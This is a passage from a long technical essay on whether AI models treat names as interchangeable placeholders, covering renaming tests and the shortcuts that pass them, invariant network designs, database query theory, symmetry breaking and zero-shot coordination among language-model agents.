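where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 10 inputs and 31 examples this is 0.45σ², and with 111 examples it is 0.09σ², because a model with more data learns more of the symmetry unaided. The model can handle inputs from new orbits only because the true relationship is linear and so is the model. The symmetry doesn't supply that knowledge.

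The proofs assume that the task has the symmetry. If it doesn't, averaging can erase a distinction that matters. The proofs also assume that all transformed versions of an input are equally likely, which is false of ordinary text, where London appears far more often than Dunmore. Finally, they assume squared error, and the formula for the linear model also assumes normally distributed inputs.

### Passing without a new ability

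A developer can also get a model to pass a renaming test by running it on many renamings of each problem, undoing the renaming in each answer and taking a majority vote. Suppose one model is right on a yes-or-no problem under 60 per cent of renamings and another under 40 per cent. Both have a violation rate of about 48 per cent. A vote over all renamings makes the first model always right and the second always wrong, and it reduces both violation rates to zero. Elesedy and Zaidi's guarantee covers averaged numbers, not majority votes, so it doesn't rule out the second model's fall from 40 per cent accuracy to zero.

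Even a model that guesses can pass a renaming test if a short program standardizes the names first. The program replaces the names in a problem with "Town 1", "Town 2" and so on, in order of first appearance, and restores them in the answer. The model then receives the same text for every renamed version, so it passes as long as the tester allows for ordinary variation between runs.

Training on renamed copies can have a similar effect. Belcamino and colleagues trained a small planning model on scrambled names, and it solved 71 per cent of scrambled tasks from familiar domains but none from two new ones. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on pairs of equivalent wordings, and it reached 100 per cent on the relations included in the training, such as "left of". On "in front of", which was not included, its two answers agreed on 58.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 57.3 per cent before training.

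Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, measured memorisation in two models trained on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is which from what each person claims. The researchers measured the share of training puzzles that a model solved in the original form but not after a small change. This share was generally higher when they altered part of one person's claim, so that the solution changed, than when they altered names or wording. A renaming test alone would therefore have underestimated how much the models had memorised. The models had also learned something general, since training on puzzles of one size usually improved their scores at other sizes.

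### Tests that a shortcut should fail

One kind of test needed alongside renaming makes a small structural change that ought to change the answer, as Xie and colleagues' altered claims do. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses both kinds. It rewords a mathematics problem, which should not change the answer, and separately changes one number and counts how often the model still gives the old answer. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes small edits to the text that change the problem fundamentally, so that a shortcut that solves the original no longer works.

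The test also needs larger problems, because with twenty towns there are more than 10⁹⁶ classes of map, and no table could hold an answer for each. Jiang and Zhai gave models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", describing lines of 4 to 1,024 people, and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. In a second version, they reworded some statements in the form "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-4.1 got both versions right for 97.0 per cent of the shortest lines and 56.8 per cent of the longest. GPT-5.4, at high reasoning effort, was almost perfect up to 1,024 people. At 2,048 it scored 94.0 per cent on the original version and 65.0 per cent on the second, but Jiang and Zhai also changed how they chose which statements to reword at that size.

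Size alone doesn't exclude every shortcut. As Jiang and Zhai acknowledge, a model can answer their question from a single statement. A person at the end of the line, such as Amy, appears in only one statement, and if it puts her in front of her neighbour, she is in front of everybody. This shortcut works for a line of any length and under any renaming. It would fail on questions about people in the middle, since each of them is in front of one neighbour and behind another.

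New structures matter for the same reason. Suppose the question is whether a driver can get from every town to every other, and a model uses the shortcut of answering yes if every town has at least one road in and one road out. This is always right on three towns. On four towns, Mathar counts 90 classes of map that pass this check, but OEIS's *Number of unlabeled strongly connected digraphs with n nodes* gives 83 in which the driver can get everywhere, so the shortcut is wrong on 7 of the 218 classes. On five towns it is wrong on 284 of 9,608, so a tester who drew classes at random would score it at about 97 per cent.

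The table shows how five policies do on this question. The starting map is a one-way ring, Arden→Bray→Corley→Arden, and the answer for it is yes. In the last map, two-way roads join Arden to Bray and Corley to Dunmore, and no road connects the two pairs.

| Policy | Ring renamed (yes) | One road reversed (no) | Ring of four (yes) | Ring of four, one road reversed (no) | Two separate pairs (no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
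| Always answers yes | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Answers yes if there are at least as many roads as towns | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Uses 16 stored answers, and says no to larger maps | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Checks that every town has a road in and a road out | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Follows the roads from every town | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

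All five pass the renaming test. Reversing a road exposes the first two, because the reversal changes the correct answer but not the number of roads. The ring of four exposes the policy that uses stored answers. If that policy answered yes for larger maps instead, it would fail on the reversed version of the ring, so the tester needs both versions.

Some shortcuts still go undetected. A policy that checks for roads in and out, and that the map is in one piece, is right on every map in the table. It fails if we add one road from Bray to Corley, joining the two pairs, because a driver who takes it can't get back. This policy is wrong on only 6 of the 218 classes of four-town maps. A tester who thinks of that map can add it, but Zhang and colleagues' argument suggests that testers are unlikely to anticipate every shortcut. A policy that reads the roads correctly only on maps below a certain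 size also goes undetected if every test map is smaller than that.

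## How can a neural network come to treat names as placeholders?

The people who build a neural network control its design and training, and they can judge it by what happens inside it as well as by its answers. Treating names as placeholders is harder for most language models, because names affect their calculations from the first step.

### A separate vector for every token

A language model first converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers, which it looks up in a table. Training adjusts each token's vector separately. The vector for "London" comes to reflect much of what the training text says about London, while the vector for a rarely mentioned town reflects very little. If a tester renames London as Dunmore, the model starts its calculations from different numbers, and nothing in its design forces it to give the same answer.

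Giving every town the same vector would remove this difference, but then the model couldn't determine whether two roads lead to the same town. It is difficult to let a network test whether two names are equal, as a domain Turing machine can, without it learning anything else about them.

### A fair training method can produce an unfair policy

A training method can treat all names alike and still produce a policy that doesn't. Think of the method as a function A that takes training data D and returns a policy. It treats names alike if renaming everything in the data renames the resulting policy in the same way:

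A(ρ(D)) = ρ·A(D).

Suppose the answer to every training problem is Arden, and the method returns the policy "always answer Arden". If we exchange Arden and Bray throughout the data, the method returns "always answer Bray". The method treats the two names alike, but each policy it returns depends on one of them.

The equation does guarantee that the policy treats all names absent from the training data alike. If ρ exchanges only such names, then ρ(D) = D, so A(D) = ρ·A(D), by the same argument as in the lemma about the four-arrow graph. The policy's support therefore contains only names from the training data. Real training starts from random numbers, so this holds for the average over many runs, not for each run.

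### Same or different?

A policy with this property may be unable to tell new names apart. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, using tasks built from templates. A template is a string with placeholders, and each template has a label. For example, αα is labelled +1 and αβ is labelled −1. Replacing different placeholders with different symbols produces examples, so AA and BB get +1, while AB and BA get −1. Templates can also contain ordinary symbols, which correspond to the fixed names. In the test, symbols that never occurred in training replace the placeholders, so the network has to give +1 to CC and −1 to CD.

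Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, fails this test however much data it has. Their network has a separate input for each combination of symbol and position, so "C in first place" is no more closely related to "C in second place" than to "D in second place". If neither C nor D occurs in training, swapping them in just the second place leaves the training data unchanged. This swap turns CC into CD, so the network's average output over many training runs must be the same for both strings. Whatever that average is, the expected squared error on at least one of them is 1 or more, which is no better than always answering 0.

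A true renaming would exchange C and D in both places. The training method treats more things alike than renaming requires, so it loses the distinction between same and different. Weights that solve the task exist, but training doesn't find them.

Attention heads help transformers, the networks behind current language models, treat names as placeholders. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions from the vectors at those positions, using the same weights throughout the text. The scores can therefore depend on whether two positions hold the same token, and renaming does not change which positions match.

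For an idealised transformer, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the error on any string that fits a template, even one made of unseen symbols, is at most

K√(log(1/δ)/n) + K√(1/v),

with probability close to 1 − δ when n, the number of training examples, is large. K is a constant that depends on the task and the network. The variety of the data, v, is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol appears as a substitute in a template. With 1,000 equally common symbols, each appears in one in 500 examples of αβ, so v is 500. Using a hundred times as many symbols divides the second term by ten. Adding more examples with the same symbols reduces only the first term.

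The proof assumes an infinitely wide, one-layer network in which training adjusts only the final weights and the answers are numbers. In experiments with ordinary transformers, performance on unseen symbols also improved as the training data grew. Adding one adjustable number to each attention head, to strengthen the comparison of a token with itself, cut the data needed on several tasks to about a tenth.

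### Copying a new name

The road problem asks for a town, so a model has to output a name as well as recognise it. The simplest such task is to answer "D" when given "D". Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a transformer layer with very long vectors makes no progress on this task at the start of training if D is not among the training symbols. The layer learns what to do with the vectors for A, B and C, but in a space of many dimensions the vector for D is almost perpendicular to all of them, so what it learns doesn't carry over to D.

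A second adjustable number per head solves this by letting the head pass a token's own vector directly to the output. The two changes added 288 parameters to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 117 million, and made it slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found in *To See the Unseen* that this solution isn't enough when a problem contains several new names. A model learns never to output tokens that don't occur in its training data, and each update pushes these tokens' output vectors in nearly the same direction. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a network's weights slightly at each step, gradually removes the random differences the vectors started with. If each step shrinks the distance between two vectors by 0.01 per cent, less than 1 per cent of it is left after 50,000 steps. Many models use the same vectors for input and output,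 so they would then treat Dunmore and Elmford as almost the same name.

Lazić and colleagues got small transformers to solve logic problems containing unseen names by adding a head for copying, training on many different symbols, and either freezing the vectors or resetting them periodically. They also found collapsed vectors in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 unused tokens reserved for later use.

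Renaming tests of large models seldom involve unseen tokens, because the tokenizer splits an unfamiliar name into familiar pieces. The usual problem with these models is instead that their tokens have acquired too much meaning.

### One stream per name

A developer can also build invariance into the network. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* gives each interchangeable name a vector with two parts. One part is learned and shared by all such names. The other is random and is redrawn each time the network runs during training, so the network can use it to tell names apart but can't attach a lasting meaning to it. Adding a new name requires only a new random part. Two draws may still lead to different answers, so the renaming equation holds for probabilities but not for every answer.

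Işık and Li removed the randomness in their Symbol-Invariant Transformer. It makes one version of the text, or stream, for each interchangeable name. In Arden's stream, a single marker replaces Arden and another marker replaces every other town. With "this" and "other" as the markers, two roads look like this:

| Stream | Road from Arden to Bray | Road from Bray to Corley |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | this → other | other → other |
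| Bray | other → this | this → other |
| Corley | other → other | other → this |

All streams go through the same weights. Arden's stream alone can't show that the road from Arden ends where the second road begins, because it has "other" in both places. The network therefore also builds a combined version of the text that every stream can access. At most positions this version is the average of the streams, but where a town's name appears, it uses that town's stream. To produce an answer, the network takes the score for "Arden" from Arden's stream and averages the scores for ordinary words over all streams.

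To prove invariance, suppose we swap Arden and Bray in the problem. Arden's stream now belongs to Bray, but its contents are the same, so renaming only changes the order of the streams. Each stream goes through the same calculation regardless of its position, and an average doesn't depend on order, so the answer is the same apart from the new names. In database terms, Işık and Li's theorem states that the network is C-generic, where C is the set of tokens with a fixed identity.

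The network can satisfy "exactly one of p and q is true" despite the lemma about automorphisms. It has to treat p and q differently, although they play identical roles in the logic, and it can do so because its input is text. Exchanging the letters gives a different text, "exactly one of q and p is true", so the network can assign true to whichever letter comes first without breaking the equation.

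Işık and Li trained small networks to solve propositional and temporal formulas. In one experiment, they relabelled the training data so that the letters in every answer first appeared in the same order. The table shows how many ordinary test formulas each network then solved.

| Network trained on the relabelled data | Propositional logic | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41.57% | 34.13% |
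| Ordinary transformer, with letters shuffled during training | 93.85% | 97.96% |
| Random vectors | 93.25% | 95.94% |
| Symbol-Invariant Transformer | 98.03% | 98.24% |

The ordinary transformer had scored 95.62 and 98.23 per cent when trained on the original data. Its training method treated all letters alike, but the relabelled data used some letters differently from others, and the network learned that pattern. Shuffling the letters during training restored nearly all the lost accuracy but didn't produce exact invariance. Alpha-covariance on propositional formulas with five letters was 93.23 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the Symbol-Invariant Transformer.

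On temporal logic, the Symbol-Invariant Transformer also scored higher than GPT-5.2, which got 86.83 per cent. Invariance probably wasn't the reason, because the ordinary transformer trained on the original data did equally well. The small networks had up to 800,000 training examples of this one task, while GPT-5.2 had four examples in its prompt.

The design helped more when propositional formulas contained more letters than any in training. On a test of longer formulas with up to ten letters, the network solved 95.05 per cent, well ahead of the other small networks, though GPT-5.2 solved 99.49 per cent of a smaller sample. Invariance didn't make up for a lack of data. After training on a tenth of the examples, the network still had perfect alpha-covariance but solved only 70.43 per cent of ordinary propositional formulas.

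The new design needs more time and memory as the number of names grows. For a text of length L, ordinary attention takes time proportional to L², and with S names the new design takes S times as long. Going from five letters to ten raised its memory use from 1.9 to 3.9 gigabytes, while an ordinary transformer's rose from 3.1 to 3.2. A computer program may have hundreds of variables, and Işık and Li accept that the computation required would then be prohibitive. Writing most programs also requires new names, which their network can't invent because a name that isn't in the input has no stream.

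Researchers can convert an existing transformer to the new design by using the vectors of two of its names as the markers and training it a little more. After one pass through the data, a converted network solved 94.75 per cent of temporal formulas with five letters, compared with 97.96 per cent before conversion. Unlike the original, it could also handle formulas with ten letters. That network was small and specialised, and a large language model would be much harder to convert.

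### Networks that never receive the names

Planning tasks allow a simpler design, because a planning file already separates objects from relations. A graph network represents each object as a node, and all nodes start with the same vector unless their properties differ. In each round, every node combines messages from related nodes and updates its vector. The network learns how to form messages for each relation, such as "on", and uses the same rule for every object. The relation names belong to C, but object names never enter the calculation, so changing them can't affect the result.

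In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner trained graph networks on small planning tasks to find general policies, meaning policies for every task in a domain, including tasks with different objects. They used no solved examples, whereas their earlier paper, *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021), used supervised training and aimed at optimal policies. Many domains have no general optimal policy, so dropping the requirement of optimality let the method work in more domains. In Blocksworld, for example, putting every block on the table first always works, but finding the shortest plan is computationally hard.

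Ordinary graph networks can't distinguish some structures that differ. Suppose one map has six towns on a single ring of two-way roads, and another has two separate rings of three. Every town starts with the same vector and has two neighbours with that vector, so all the towns on both maps still have identical vectors after every round. The network therefore can't distinguish the map where a driver can reach every town from the one where that's impossible, although a generic query can, because no renaming turns one map into the other.

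Like the fully connected network, the graph network treats some things alike even though they aren't renamings of each other. Starting each town with a random vector can separate the maps, but the answers may then depend on which vectors are drawn, as they do with random vectors for tokens. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner returned to the problem of expressive power in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024).

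### Roles inside a language model

Ordinary language models are not specially designed to handle names, but they may still learn to treat them as placeholders. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a mechanism that does this in Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave the model two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and asked it to complete a third. The tokens were random. For ABA, the model might see "pen cup pen", "hat sun hat" and then "key box", where the correct next word is "key". It was right 95 per cent of the time.

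They found three groups of attention heads, working in sequence:

- In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the tokens within an example and mark each one's role, A or B.
- In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the roles in the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
- In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that has this role in the current example.

The evidence comes from interventions on pairs of prompts such as "pen cup pen", which follows ABA, and "cup pen pen", which follows ABB. Both end in "pen", but the last "pen" has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. The researchers ran the model on both prompts and copied a head's output at that position from one run into the other. If the head passes on only the word, this should change nothing. If it passes on the role, the model should shift towards the answer that the other rule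 gives. Copying the outputs of heads in the first two groups produced this shift.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues also removed heads. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero as they removed the heads with the strongest effects. When they removed the heads with the weakest effects in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to get the same drop. They used only 20 prompts for each of these two experiments, and for the first they chose prompts that the model had answered correctly.

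A domain Turing machine also compares and copies tokens, but in the model, the outputs of the first two groups still carried some information about which tokens were present. Yang, Campbell and colleagues suggest that this may explain why content affects models' reasoning.

### Letters whose meaning keeps changing

A model trained on ordinary text can store facts about a token in its vector. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) prevented this in *In-Context Algebra* by changing what each token meant from one training sequence to the next. They trained a small transformer on finite groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set, such as adding hours on a clock. Each sequence contained up to 200 facts such as "kb = i", written with 16 symbols, and the model had to predict the results. The symbol k might stand for three o'clock in one sequence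 and seven o'clock in the next.

The model could answer many questions by copying, since about 90 per cent of the final facts in long sequences had appeared earlier, either unchanged or with the first two symbols swapped. But it was also nearly perfect when neither version had appeared, and on eight-member groups that were absent from training.

Interventions revealed some of the network's methods. In any group, one member, the identity, leaves every other member unchanged when combined with it. If "dc = c" appears, then d is the identity, so "dp" must equal p. Given "dp", one attention head raised the scores of both d and p as answers, and another lowered the score of d because earlier facts had shown it to be the identity. When Todd and colleagues inserted a false fact that made a different symbol look like the identity, the second head lowered that symbol's score instead.

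The model also had a structural shortcut. The head that answered "kc" by copying f from "kc = f" would copy it from "ck = f" if the first fact was missing. This is right for hours on a clock, where order doesn't matter, but can be wrong for other groups in the training data, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. More than 97 per cent of the time, the head raised the score of whichever symbol it attended to, even when that symbol was wrong. Renaming the symbols cannot expose the shortcut, because it works the same way whatever the symbols are.

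The model did much worse on questions that required chaining facts together using associativity, the rule that (xy)z = x(yz), and got only about 60 per cent of them right. Changing the meanings of the symbols forced it to work from the relations between them, but it didn't learn every relation that matters in a group.

### What interventions add

Two models can be equally accurate but work differently inside. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They measured a "flip rate", the share of cases in which changing a model's internal signal for a role makes it give the answer the other rule requires. Models trained on these two rules with a vocabulary of 100 tokens solved new problems, but their flip rate was only 5 per cent. Training on ten rules raised it to 95 per cent,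 and keeping two rules but using at least 500 tokens raised it to close to 100 per cent. Some models with small vocabularies also developed a high flip rate after much longer training.

In another experiment, some tokens appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B. When every token had a fixed role, accuracy on problems that kept these roles was still almost perfect, but the flip rate was near zero. With a vocabulary of 100, such models failed when Li and Webb swapped the two sets of tokens. This swap is a renaming, so a behavioural test can expose the fault, but only if it moves tokens between the sets rather than shuffling them within each set. A low flip rate can warn of the fault without a search for the right renaming, although the researcher must already have an idea of which internal signal to look for.

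Li and Webb also found flip rates of 100 per cent in networks without attention. This need not contradict Boix-Adserà and colleagues' theorem about fully connected networks, because the theorem concerns symbols that never occur in training, and Li and Webb drew their tokens from a vocabulary that the networks had trained on. Their networks also used the same vector for a token in every position, whereas the theorem assumes a separate input for each position. Both results fit the view that varied data matter a great deal, and neither implies that a network will handle a symbol it has never encountered.

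The evidence about large models is still narrow. Yang, Campbell and colleagues studied one model from 2024 on a very simple task, and Li and Webb's small transformers reproduced only the first of that model's three groups of heads. An intervention that works in one format may fail in another. According to *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found this for function vectors, which are internal signals that represent a task. This matters for the Llama result because the heads that predict the next role were largely the same ones that produce function vectors.

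*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) found that, in models that handle both images and text, a few attention heads carried most of the effect of relations between objects. Switching off the three strongest in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance, but the model was still right 100 per cent of the time when it reasoned step by step in text. The models that do best on renamed planning and mathematics problems also reason at length, so we may learn little about how they handle names by studying the heads that matter for quick answers.

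## When should a good policy depend on names?

Some tasks require a policy's answers to depend on interchangeable names, even though earlier sections mostly treated such dependence as a fault. A policy choosing between options that are exactly alike needs something to break the tie. A policy that learns from experience also has to trust some descriptions of the world more than others of the same form.

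### Picking one of two identical nodes

Suppose a graph has two nodes, a and b, with an arrow from each to the other, and the task is to pick one node. Swapping a and b leaves the graph unchanged, so by the lemma about automorphisms, a generic query must return both nodes or neither. So no deterministic renaming-invariant procedure can do the task, even though either node would be a right answer.

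The problem is common in practice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied integer linear programs in *When GNNs meet symmetry in ILPs*. In these problems, a planner chooses whole numbers that minimise a cost under constraints. About 32 per cent of the problems in a widely used collection have some symmetry. For example, if a firm must send exactly one of two identical vans, the solution is 1 for one van and 0 for the other. A graph network gives both vans the same number, so after rounding it sends both or neither.

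Chen and colleagues broke the ties by adding random labels to the input. They tested this on assigning steel orders to slabs, a problem with about 23,000 variables, and measured the error on the half of the variables where the network's output was closest to a whole number. Without labels, the average error (roughly the number of wrong values) was 57.7. Giving every variable its own random number cut it to 34.7. Giving different labels only to interchangeable variables cut it to 1.5, probably because the network then had fewer meaningless differences to learn to ignore.

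### Using an order without depending on it

Another way to break a tie is to put the names in order and take the first, but the choice then depends on the names. A procedure can also use an order to reach an answer that doesn't depend on it. To find out whether a firm has an even number of employees, we can go down an alphabetical list, calling the first person odd, the next even, and so on. The last person's label is the answer, and it is the same in any order. *Order-Invariant CFO Contains Local-Order-Invariant FO* (2026) calls a query like this order-invariant, and every order-invariant query is generic.

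The order can greatly affect what a query language can express. Fixpoint logic is first-order logic plus an operation that applies a formula repeatedly until it yields nothing new. It can find all the pairs of cities that a chain of flights connects, by starting with the direct flights and adding longer connections in each round. But Chandra and Harel showed that without an order, this logic can't determine whether the number of people in a dataset is even. If nothing in the data distinguishes the people, each round has to treat them all alike, so the logic can't go through them one by one.

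Fixpoint logic can express far more when the names have an order. Immerman, in *Relational Queries Computable in Polynomial Time*, proved that it then expresses exactly the queries that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the database's size. Moshe Vardi proved the same result independently.

The proof describes a computation as a table, with a row for each moment and a column for each cell of a Turing machine's tape. Each entry depends on three neighbouring entries in the row above, so a formula can fill in one row per round. The formula must define which cells are neighbours and which moment comes next. An order on n names makes this possible, because the names can serve as the digits 0 to n − 1, and lists of k names as the numbers from 0 to nᵏ − 1.

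Theorists want a logic that expresses exactly the generic polynomial-time queries without using an order. According to *Group Order Logic* (2025), no such logic was known. Fixpoint logic without an order cannot express them all, and Gnatenko (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this in *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*. Adding counting is not enough either.

Choiceless polynomial time is a leading candidate for a method that can express every polynomial-time property without depending on names. Many ordinary algorithms begin with an instruction like "start from any town". A choiceless procedure must instead follow all the possible starts in parallel, and it stores the results as nested sets, which have no first member. The work grows quickly. Twenty interchangeable towns have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so the rules put a polynomial bound on the size of the sets. Pago (2024) notes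 in *Choiceless Computation and Symmetry* that the question of whether the method can express every polynomial-time property had been open for more than 20 years.

Pago's result suggests that choiceless procedures can't solve every problem in polynomial time that ordinary algorithms can. A hypercube is a highly symmetric graph whose nodes are strings of 0s and 1s, with an edge between any two strings that differ in one place. Pago proved that no choiceless procedure can sort the nodes of every hypercube into a sequence of small groups. The best known choiceless techniques need such a sequence to solve one problem that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time. The proof doesn't rule out other choiceless techniques for that problem.

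These results matter for judging a policy's internal steps. A program that answers a generic query by sorting towns alphabetically may be using the names only to avoid a much longer computation.

### Equally good answers

We can also keep invariance by allowing more than one answer. A non-deterministic query may have several possible results for the same database, and it is generic if renaming the database renames all the possible results in the same way. "Pick any node" is generic in this sense. But on the four-arrow graph it may return a, which has arrows out, or c, which has none, and a user may care about the difference.

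In *A semi-deterministic approach to object creation and non-determinism in database queries*, Van den Bussche and Van Gucht define a narrower class. A query is semi-deterministic if, for any two of its possible results, some automorphism of the input turns one into the other. The only choice left is between names that play identical roles. Picking any node meets this condition on the two-node graph, where exchanging a and b turns {a} into {b}, but not on the four-arrow graph, where no automorphism turns {a} into {c}.

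If a semi-deterministic query has a yes-or-no answer, all its possible results are the same, because the answer contains no names for an automorphism to change. If a program repeats a semi-deterministic step and one possible run halts, every run halts after the same number of rounds. Semi-deterministic queries can also count. Given only a list of people, we can cross them off one at a time and track whether the number crossed off is odd or even. The order doesn't matter because the people are interchangeable. Van den Bussche and Van Gucht show that a more elaborate version of this idea answers every polynomial-time counting query efficiently.

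However, semi-determinism is hard to verify. No algorithm can always determine from a program's text whether the program is semi-deterministic. Checking each choice while the program runs is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are renamed copies of each other.

Kaba and Ravanbakhsh propose a very similar idea, "relaxed equivariance", in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*. It requires the output for a renamed input to match the renamed original output only up to an automorphism of the input. A tester could score answers the same way, counting Arden and Bray, the two interchangeable towns with roads to Corley, as matching.

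Random choice is the third remedy. A policy that picks a and b with probability one half each satisfies the version of the renaming equation that compares probabilities. *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* makes this the general solution for neural networks by replacing invariant functions with invariant distributions. Many problems in physics need random choice. For example, if we press on both ends of an upright ruler, it buckles to the left or right. An invariant network that predicts one shape must predict a straight ruler, even though the ruler doesn't stay straight. *Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems* (2025) instead starts from random noise that favours neither side and passes it through an invariant network, so each sample buckles one way and both ways are equally likely.

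Other designs add a marker to the input, much as database theorists mark a special node. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) gives the network an extra object that singles out one of the symmetric options. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) uses the same extra input for every problem, and a developer can change that input to choose which symmetries a single network respects.

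### Ten levers and a stranger

Random choice works when one policy acts alone, but it often fails when two players have to make the same choice without communicating. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. If both players pull the same lever, each receives the amount it pays. Otherwise, they get nothing.

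In self-play, a common way to train players, one learner controls both sides. The learner soon settles on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, say the third, and always gets that reward when it plays with its own copy. A learner trained separately may settle on any of the nine, so two such players choose the same lever only one time in nine.

| Policy | Expected payoff with its own copy | Expected payoff with a separately trained player of the same kind |
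|---|---|---|
| A fixed lever chosen in self-play | 1 | 0.11 |
| A random lever among the nine | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Players who share no labels for the levers should pull the odd one. It is the only lever they can identify by its role in the game, since renaming can exchange the other nine. But if both players know the levers by the same numbers and have agreed to pull the lowest-numbered lever that pays 1, they earn 1 every time. A policy that depends on names is then better than any invariant policy, as long as the partner knows the same names and uses them the same way. People often rely on such shared knowledge. In a well-known example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two friends who lose each other in New York can hope to meet at a famous place because each expects the other to think of it.

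Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, randomly relabels one player's view of the game in every round of training. A policy of pulling the third lever then scores only 1/9 on average, so the learner switches to the lever that scores 0.9. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that rewarding randomness strongly enough during training can have a similar effect, without anyone having to list the symmetries. In one of their games, the players score 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and score 1 if either chooses the third. Players trained by self-play settle on the first or second action, and average 0 with strangers. If the reward for randomness is large enough and each player takes its most probable action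 after training, they all choose the third and score 1. In some games, however, a reward for randomness large enough to make all players agree also makes them play very badly.

Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built the symmetry into the network by averaging over relabelled versions of the game. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The five card colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to relabel them. Agents trained with other-play scored 23.9 out of 25 with copies of themselves but only 15.3 with separately trained partners. Averaging over ten of the relabellings raised the score with these partners to 16.1 and cut the share of games that scored zero from 30.8 to 19.7 per cent. Most of the gap between the two kinds of partner remained, so colour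 names were only part of the problem.

### When invariant policies disagree

Part of the remaining gap may come from ties between policies. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formally defined a problem for players without shared labels, which they call label-free coordination. Each of several developers receives the same game with its states, actions and observations randomly relabelled. They all train players with the same learning algorithm, and then one player from each developer joins a common game. The problem is to find the algorithm with the highest expected payoff.

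Other-play doesn't always solve it. Suppose two players each choose one of two identical levers, in each of two rounds. They score 1 in a round if they match and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. In the first round they can only choose at random, which scores 0 on average. If they happen to match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Either rule scores ½ on average when both players follow it. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they never match in the second round after matching in the first, and their average score is −½.

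Both rules are renaming-invariant, so other-play doesn't distinguish between them. Treutlein and colleagues therefore added a tie-breaker that gives each policy a score independent of the labels and picks the policy with the highest score. They proved that other-play with such a tie-breaker is optimal. However, their scores came from a randomly generated neural network that all the developers had to share, so the developers still relied on an arbitrary convention. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the formal problem doesn't capture what researchers wanted from it, and they would prefer developers to share only general ideas, such as "repeat what worked". Such ideas are a reasonable way to choose between the two rules, but they don't follow from symmetry.

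### Language models and shared names

Language models read the labels of their options, so they could in principle use names to coordinate as people do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with several small games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal, but she and Bob haven't agreed on what the light means. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which takes 5 off the reward but guarantees a net reward of 5. If Bob is equally likely to read the signal either way, signalling earns 0 on average, so removing the wall is better.

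Many models signalled anyway. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that "on" goes with "cat", while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "dog" as the natural meaning of "on". Names also changed behaviour when they should not have. When the signals changed from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", GPT models removed the wall more often and Qwen3-14B less often, although the payoffs were the same.

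When the models wrote programs to play the games, they often matched options in alphabetical order, which can work. In a game with cards A and C and actions 1 and 2, programs from different models almost always paired A with 1 and C with 2, and earned more than methods that ignore names and play safe. But this convention is fragile because translation can change the order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

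In another game, names and payoffs favored different choices. One lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different lever had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the best-paying option in games of this type, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Either choice would have been good if everyone had made it.

Hayler and colleagues then added an instruction to avoid any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace. This amounts to asking the model to run a renaming test on its own plan. With the instruction, the models consistently removed the wall. But it made them too cautious in games where players could have built up a convention during play.

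### Green and grue
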